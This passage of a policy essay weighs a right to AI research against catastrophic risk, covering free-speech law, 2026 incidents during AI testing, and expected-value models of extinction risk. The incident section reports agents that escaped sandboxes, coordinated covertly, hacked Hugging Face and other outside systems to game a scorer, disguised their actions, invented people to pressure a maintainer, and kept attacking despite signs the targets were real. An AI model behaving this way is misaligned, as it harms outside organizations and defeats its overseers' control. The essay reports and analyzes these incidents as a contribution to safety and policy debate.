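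Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, takes the more workable view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of serious harm without sufficient reason, and also a limited right to do things that put others at risk. Curiosity might justify a small risk of a laboratory fire, but it is hard to see how curiosity or profit could justify a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing most people alive.

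The normalcy of a harm may matter as well as its probability. Smith distinguishes the two, and counts a harm as normal, roughly, if it would need no special explanation. A crash involving a careful driver usually needs one, but a death at Russian roulette does not, however many empty chambers the gun has. The distinction helps to explain a disagreement about AI between people who might even agree on the probability of harm. Those who expect training to produce systems that resist control by default see frontier research as Russian roulette, and those who think this would take a series of unusual failures see it as careful driving.

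No researcher can ask eight billion people for consent, which would settle whether dangerous research is permissible, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would let any one person veto a project. The usual substitute is a political decision. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants society to decide, after open debate, whether the risks of controversial research are acceptable. It also interprets Article 15 of the treaty that protects researchers as giving everyone a part in decisions about the direction of science. A vote is still a poor substitute for consent, particularly for people in other countries, who would share the danger but have no vote in the country where the data center is located.

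### A published algorithm

An algorithm is a method written out in steps, such as a new way to train a model. Publishing one is close to the center of what Mill and Polanyi defended. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech, probably protects such publication too. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterward.

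The best-known court opinion on computer code came from a dispute about encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to "export" it. Under later rules, posting such code on the internet could count as export.

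In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can also control a computer, but the majority held that expression is still protected when it also has a function. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building encryption machines, since most people who want it have no interest in discussing it.

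The holding was narrow. The majority objected that officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, that applications referred to the president had no deadline, and that no court could review a refusal. They expressly declined to hold that all software is expressive. The opinion also binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (September 1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

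Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models. They base this on *Bernstein* and later cases, including *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a different appeals court also held that source code is protected. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous AI, so their conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for them.

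Mark and Scher also consider letting the government classify AI research as it classifies nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. They expect courts to treat a similar scheme for AI as a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. This test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

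One judge has found that the government met the test. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee, barred a magazine from printing the technical parts of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. His main reason was the "disparity of risk" between the two possible mistakes. He thought that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, but that people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, while wrongly ruling against the government could open the way to nuclear annihilation.

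This reasoning proves too much, because anyone who can imagine a big enough catastrophe can outweigh any amount of free speech. It also fits badly with the word "surely", since most of Judge Warren's reasons concerned what the article could do for another country's weapons program. No higher court ever decided whether he was right. Others published the secret, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

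AI research would be harder to suppress than the design of a bomb. Judge Warren knew how destructive hydrogen bombs are, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Models under test have since broken into outside organizations' systems, but this is far less destructive than thermonuclear war. A country that learns a bomb's design still needs rare materials and a large industry, while someone who reads about a better training method may need only computers. This makes secrecy harder to enforce, but it also increases the harm a dangerous publication could do.

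Scientists who have a right to publish can still choose not to, even when no law requires their silence. In 1940 physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The case shows that publishing a single number can matter a great deal.

### Released model weights

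Calling a file of weights speech is much less natural. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because nobody can discuss trillions of numbers one by one as the expression of an idea. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. This misreads *Bernstein*, in which the judges wrote in a footnote that they expressed "no opinion" on object code because Snuffle did not involve any. The comparison may still be a good one, but *Bernstein* doesn't support their conclusion that weights are probably unprotected.

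There are reasonable arguments that the First Amendment protects the release of model weights. Researchers release weights so that others can study them, and weights will convey more as people get better at interpreting a network's internal workings. People also use models to write, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the resulting text as the user's own speech. A law that kept a model from the public could therefore burden speech even if the weights were not speech, much as a limit on printing presses would burden newspapers.

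The moral difference between an algorithm and a set of weights is clearer than the legal one. Someone who reads a paper on training methods still needs money and computers to use them, whereas someone who downloads a dangerous model already has a trained model, and the developer cannot take it back. Releasing such a model is closer to arming the mob in Mill's example than to printing an article about corn dealers. Most released models are not dangerous in this way, and their developers have as good a claim to be left alone as other researchers.

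Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for releases to survive in court even if model weights count as speech, provided it has clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked the first three. If the federal government made its current testing framework compulsory but kept the criteria unpublished, the framework would lack clear standards.

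A rule aimed at what a model will write, such as instructions for biological weapons, might have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to draw the rule narrowly to serve a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think biological weapons fit this precedent well, but that some judges may find loss of control too abstract. Restrictions may therefore be hardest to defend in court when they target loss of control, the danger that most worries many of their supporters.

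Congress would also have to act first. According to Mark and Scher, no agency now has the power to license frontier models or classify AI research, and courts demand explicit authority for rules of such economic importance. Ordinary rulemaking can involve two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, plus a period for public comment. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the regulator from much of this process so that it can keep up with the technology. Changing rules quickly is in some tension with giving developers clear standards, which help only if they last long enough for developers to follow them.

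### A large training run

A training run is an experiment, and the developer communicates nothing to the public until it publishes something about the run. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption rules with a law requiring building permits. A newspaper cannot challenge such a law in advance as a prior restraint, even though a vindictive official might use it to block a new printing plant. A permit for very large training runs would resemble a building permit if officials looked only at the computing power and the safety precautions, but it would resemble censorship if they could refuse because they disliked what the model might write.

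An outright ban is riskier in court than a permit requirement. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment covers AI development, a moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint.

Limiting training runs also limits what anyone can learn about larger models, and a defender of free inquiry can object to that. Medicine has long accepted the same kind of loss. Doctors could learn a lot by experimenting on people without their consent, but no right to research permits it. The UN committee gives protecting human subjects' consent as a reason to restrict the research process. If a training run endangers the public, people outside the company are in a similar position to people experimented on without consent, although the developer does nothing to them directly.

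The comparison fails if the training run endangers nobody. The right fully protects a student who trains a small model on a laptop. It would equally protect a frontier developer who could reliably contain the finished model, prevent its theft, and leave it unused until tests showed it was safe.

### What the right would block

A right to research would block a general ban on AI research, a ban on studying or discussing dangerous systems, and any license that an official could grant or refuse at will. It would also nearly always stop the government from forcing researchers to keep a training method secret. The government could plausibly require secrecy if a result came close to being instructions for causing a catastrophe, but even then it would need strong evidence and some chance that secrecy would work.

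Modest restrictions, such as incident reports and audits, are mostly compatible with the right. Licensing the release of dangerous weights is too, provided the license has the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. The right even allows limits or bans on training runs that seriously endanger outsiders, although a ban broader or longer than the danger required would fail the UN committee's test.

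For training runs, the right mainly puts the burden of proof on the government. If the government had to meet the Pentagon Papers test, which requires near certainty of harm, it could almost never stop a training run. A lower standard makes more sense for experiments than for publications, because the right to experiment is weaker and the people at risk have rights of their own.

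## Harm caused by AI research before release

An AI model can cause harm outside the laboratory while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, a British government institute and a group of independent researchers disclosed similar incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. It ran the models as agents, which worked through long tasks on their own with software tools. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because those filters would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an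 isolated computing environment with no direct internet access and no permitted contact with other agents.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12, when an agent left a note for others on an internal service that supplied software packages. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. The next warning came on July 4, when heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package service. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the messages. The security team rebuilt the service, accidentally erasing the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing.

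By July 8 the agents had a new message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10 one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents got into its servers the next day, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

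Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained full control of a computer cluster before a security alert exposed them on July 19. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

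The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also entered four accounts on four other online services.

The agents did all this to get a better score. OpenAI at first reported that they were looking for the answers, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject such flags. OpenAI's scorer never checked for this, so they could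 have submitted the flags and received full marks without attacking anyone.

METR's account has limits, most of which METR acknowledges. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

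### Other incidents during research

In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers, Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents used the wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and evading OpenAI's restrictions. The tasks looked like the technical questions that companies use to train and test models, which suggests that this behavior isn't confined to hacking tests.

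The wiki's moderator was the person most directly affected. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the edits started on May 24 and the moderator began cleaning up on June 2. Later in June, the agents detected the deletions and made backup copies. Independent researchers discovered the activity in late August and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to two people familiar with the matter. The company replied that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and that it had disclosed relevant incidents. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher.

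Anthropic found its own cases by searching old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in simulated networks built by an outside contractor. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the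 target was real.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. Anthropic disclosed all three on July 30, a week after it started looking. It had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to secretly insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the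 activity on July 28, three days after it began, stopped every run within an hour, and disclosed the incident publicly on August 4.

### Bad security or hazardous research

One explanation is that these were ordinary failures of computer security. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. OpenAI also made many ordinary mistakes, including missing warnings, giving agents impossible tasks, and not running its usual monitoring on the test. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. If this explanation is right, developers need better sandboxes,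 live monitoring, solvable tasks and clear instructions about what is off limits, but can otherwise continue their research as before.

The other explanation is that the research itself is hazardous, and becomes more so as models improve. Training rewards a high score, and a more capable model can find more ways to get one, including ways its developers never thought to block. The agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox through previously unknown flaws, not because it had simply been left open. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

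Anthropic tested part of this explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model did not misbehave as much before this training. This is good evidence that faulty training can produce such behavior, but it doesn't show that faulty training caused any particular incident.

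Anthropic also changed its mind about its own incidents after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with added signs that the systems the model was attacking were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, and regrets relying so much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

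It is less clear whether the hazard grows with capability. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Better training may therefore make models safer even as they become more capable. But the newer models misbehaved only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to real systems. A more capable model can also do more damage when it does misbehave.

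The two explanations predict different outcomes now that developers have tightened security. If poor security was the problem, incidents should become very rare and stay rare as models improve. If the research is hazardous in itself, new models will escape from sandboxes that held older ones, and will break rules even when an honest solution is available. AISI has already seen a little of this rule-breaking, since some of its agents misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. A fair test would put successive models in the same sandbox, with solvable tasks, and count both attempted and successful escapes.

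Investigators would also have to look at training. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs produced the misbehavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. For now, poor security explains how Claude reached the internet but not everything it did there. It explains even less of what happened at OpenAI, where agents broke through the isolation meant to contain them.

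These incidents show that a model pursuing a trivial goal can defeat its containment and go unnoticed for days, which is one step in the argument about loss of control. They provide much less evidence that a model would resist being shut down, or that it would succeed if it tried, and they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test, some refused to join the attack, and Hugging Face could shut the agents out by revoking their access. OpenAI deactivated the research model afterward. About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions that agents had disguised, but these were small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer, not people.

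### California's suit against OpenAI

Supporters of permissionless innovation would generally let courts deal with harm after it happens. California is now trying this. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and one of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That argument may help OpenAI in court, but if every lab has the problem, the case for a rule covering all of them is stronger.

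The fines may be too small to deter a company that trains frontier models. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, which would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each entity. The court might count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. An order requiring OpenAI to change how it runs its tests could matter more than the money, but it would come only after the harm and would bind only OpenAI.

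Liability also depends on somebody finding out what happened. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores has asked whether OpenAI deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory requirements. The wiki episode is good evidence that voluntary disclosure is not enough, because the moderator of a small website has little chance of tracing odd edits to a frontier developer, let alone suing it.

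Liability could be an adequate remedy for a break-in on the scale of the Hugging Face attack if developers also had to report every incident. The victim survived, the culprit is known, and OpenAI can pay. A catastrophe might meet none of these conditions, so even a complete victory for California would provide little evidence about whether liability is enough for the risks that most worry supporters of restriction.

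### Where rules would have to begin

Running a hacking test is, in a sense, a way of using a model, as people who think only use does harm could point out. But if a test counts as use, regulating use means regulating research, which they wanted to avoid.

A rule that took effect at release would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Even a rule that took effect at testing would have come too late for the first messages, which agents exchanged during training. The rule would have to apply from the point when a developer first gives a model tools that could affect outside systems. It would also have to cover contractors and government testers, since one company's contractor built the faulty exercises and AISI's agents attacked people while running in a government laboratory. Most AI research would fall outside such a rule, including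 theorems, published analysis, and the training of models that cannot act on anything.

The incidents support modest duties to isolate models, monitor them and report failures, but do not by themselves justify a ban. Both companies nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training, was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused its riskier tests and training tasks.

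OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were running hacking tests to find out what the models could do before people relied on them. If the law made such tests too expensive or legally risky, developers would run fewer of them and release models they understood less well. The law should therefore require developers to contain their tests without discouraging them from testing.

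## Deciding when the odds can be estimated

If someone could put numbers on the benefits of building more advanced AI and on the chance that it ends in catastrophe, they could compare the two by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. People disagree about the inputs to this calculation, especially how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefits, and whose lives count.

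### The break-even point

Say that a project either succeeds, which adds a benefit B to the world as it would otherwise be, or ends in a catastrophe, which costs a loss L. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the project's expected value is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive when

p < B/(B + L).

If the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, L is 99B and the limit is 1%. By the same rule, anyone who accepts a 10% risk has to think the catastrophe would be less than nine times as bad as success would be good.

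This rule compares going ahead with never going ahead, but many restrictions would only delay the work. For someone who will go ahead eventually, L has to be the whole difference in value between success and catastrophe, including the lost benefit. Suppose this L is 100 and a year's delay loses 1. Each percentage point of risk then adds an expected loss of 1, so waiting a year is better if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point. The starting level of risk doesn't matter, since a cut from 30% to 28% reduces the expected loss as much as a cut from 3% to 1%.

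Even if building advanced AI now is worth the risk, waiting may be better. Let B be 10 and the loss compared with today be 90, so the limit on risk is 10%. At a risk of 5%, going ahead now has an expected value of 5. If a year of safety work would reduce the risk to 3% and the delay would subtract 1 from the expected value, waiting has an expected value of 6.

### Growth against extinction

Using the rule requires measuring wealth and extinction in the same units. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford does this with the methods economists use to value human life. He assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but that each year of using it would carry a fixed chance of killing everyone. In his model, society chooses when to stop using it.

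The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a typical estimate values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, another year of it costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and adds 10% to consumption, so it is worth having. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so how sharply the answer changes between them matters more than either answer.

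At the 1% risk, society should still stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number that Jones calls γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. With γ at 1, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

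In a second version of the model, society faces a single risk of extinction at the start, and Jones calculates how large that risk can be before society should refuse it. He compares 10% growth with an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite overnight. He also considers AI that halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

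| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction, because wellbeing has a ceiling. If being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above 7. A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk, but ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting for the delay, so the justified risk falls to one in 14, or 7.1%. Longer lives have no such ceiling, because an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction.

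The evidence doesn't settle the value of γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries values between 0.7 and 2 to cover the reasonable estimates, a range that includes the crucial value of 1. It also points out that this method uses people's willingness to shift consumption between years to estimate how much extinction risk humanity would accept, which is a big leap. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Many readers will share that reaction, but it doesn't measure γ.

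Jones's figures also describe Americans. In his model with γ at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only two and a half times their yearly consumption, so that person should accept the 2% yearly risk that an average American should refuse. Most people in the world are poorer still, so a limit based on American incomes would be stricter than many of them would choose. But Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is worse than that should want lower limits than his.

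### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a cautious answer without assuming that extra wealth matters less as people get richer. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology leads to disaster, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times the output of the affected industries, and half the industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it.

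Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because its misuse does more damage, and because more of its value lies in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of the total. This holds only when the damage is large. If an industry would still be better off with the technology after a disaster, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

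Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax its use or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looked unlikely. Their model supports regulating use much more than regulating research, since it assumes that the technology does no damage until an industry adopts it. In the model, society also has time to learn from a decade without disaster, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

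### Living people and future generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to make extinction by AI a serious subject, has since calculated how much risk of extinction would be worth taking. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who are already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend that to about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence causes extinction, launching it immediately is better than never launching it when 1,400(1 − p) is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

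Bostrom compares this to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient will die without the operation, so its risk has to be weighed against the risk of doing nothing. The analogy is a fair reply to people who talk as though doing nothing were safe. But the patient gets to choose, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be making that choice for everyone.

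The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. The results are much less extreme when Bostrom allows safety work to reduce the risk over time. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months. The best delay is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

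The delay rule explains these numbers. In Bostrom's model one person in 40 dies each year, and at a risk of 20% each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life. A year's delay therefore does about as much harm as adding two percentage points of risk, and the first year of safety work removes roughly that much. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting only means that more people die before the launch, so the best choice is to launch immediately even at a risk of 95%. This result depends on the discount rate. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3%, the best choice without safety progress is never to launch if the risk is 50% or more.

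The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a death rate of one in 40 people a year. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the people alive. The real rate is lower than the model's because most people are far from the age at which they are likely to die. At the real rate, a year's delay does about a third as much harm as in the model, and the best wait increases from eight months to several years.

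Bostrom advises moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing before full deployment, usually for between a few months and a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. But his model assumes the danger comes only at launch. OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was still testing them, and if a far more capable system could do the same, the pause would have to come before anyone trained it. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by pushing the work into military programs or less careful countries. In the delay rule, such a pause might not reduce the risk at all, or might even raise it.

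Counting future generations changes the delay rule more than anything else. They lose almost nothing if the benefits arrive ten years later, provided humanity survives. For them, the main danger of a year's delay is that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom, who left this perspective for later work, acknowledges that even very long delays can be best on such a view.

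If the choice is between taking the gamble now and never taking it, giving weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with γ at 2, putting more weight on the future reduces the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. When he fixes the number of births, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results assume that people must take the gamble now or do without the longer lives. If safer AI or ordinary medicine could deliver the same gain a few decades later, future generations would have very little reason to want the gamble.

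*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could quite easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more risk. The developers who decide when to launch are all alive now, and some are no longer young, so their own interests favor launching sooner than a government that cared about its citizens' grandchildren would allow.

### A fixed ceiling on risk

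Governments often set a ceiling on risk instead of weighing costs and benefits case by case. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they know how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, and can calculate the chance that several fail together.

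Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants a far lower limit on the risk of extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year, much stricter than the American benchmark. He concludes that an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. According to NDTV, he has also urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

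Russell says current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. If the risk were 10%, as some AI executives think, they would be at least ten million times too dangerous. Under the break-even rule, his more lenient limit on the risk makes sense only if extinction is about 100 million times as bad as success is good. That ratio is plausible for a slightly better chatbot but hard to defend for a technology that might cure most diseases, unless people could get the cures some safer way.

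Others would accept a much higher risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not name a limit but thinks the present risk is far above what he would accept. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

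Häggström also warns against applying a risk ceiling to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The ceiling has to cover all developers together over a fixed period, and someone has to divide the allowed risk among them. Aviation regulators face less of this problem because other flights can continue after a crash.

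The best-known limit on acceptable extinction risk comes from the atomic bomb project. Before the first test in July 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, discussed this in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure from the same interview as one in three million, which is one-ninth of three in a million.

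Neither version is a good precedent. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, although Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, told Horgan it had never occurred to him that the test would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists who studied the question also thought ignition very unlikely, but Häggström notes that in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". The story is decent evidence of how much risk Compton thought acceptable in wartime, but poor evidence that anyone had measured the risk.

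Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, nevertheless wants AI companies to follow Compton's example and calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He thinks that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He himself calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

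The physicists of 1945 could at least base their work on known nuclear reactions. Calculating a Compton constant requires assumptions about how a system that doesn't exist yet will behave and how well its developers will guard it, and the result is only as reliable as those assumptions. The calculation could still be useful if companies had to publish it, because outsiders could then see which assumptions made the risk look small.

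### Applying the rules to experts' estimates

Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and that Dario Amodei has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

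Some estimates are much lower. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to JLW Newsletter (2026). EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% from a survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, so a minority must have given very high numbers. It also lists an estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The survey and the superforecasters' estimate predate most of the recent major advances in AI, and both the newsletter and the EA Crux Project page are secondary sources.

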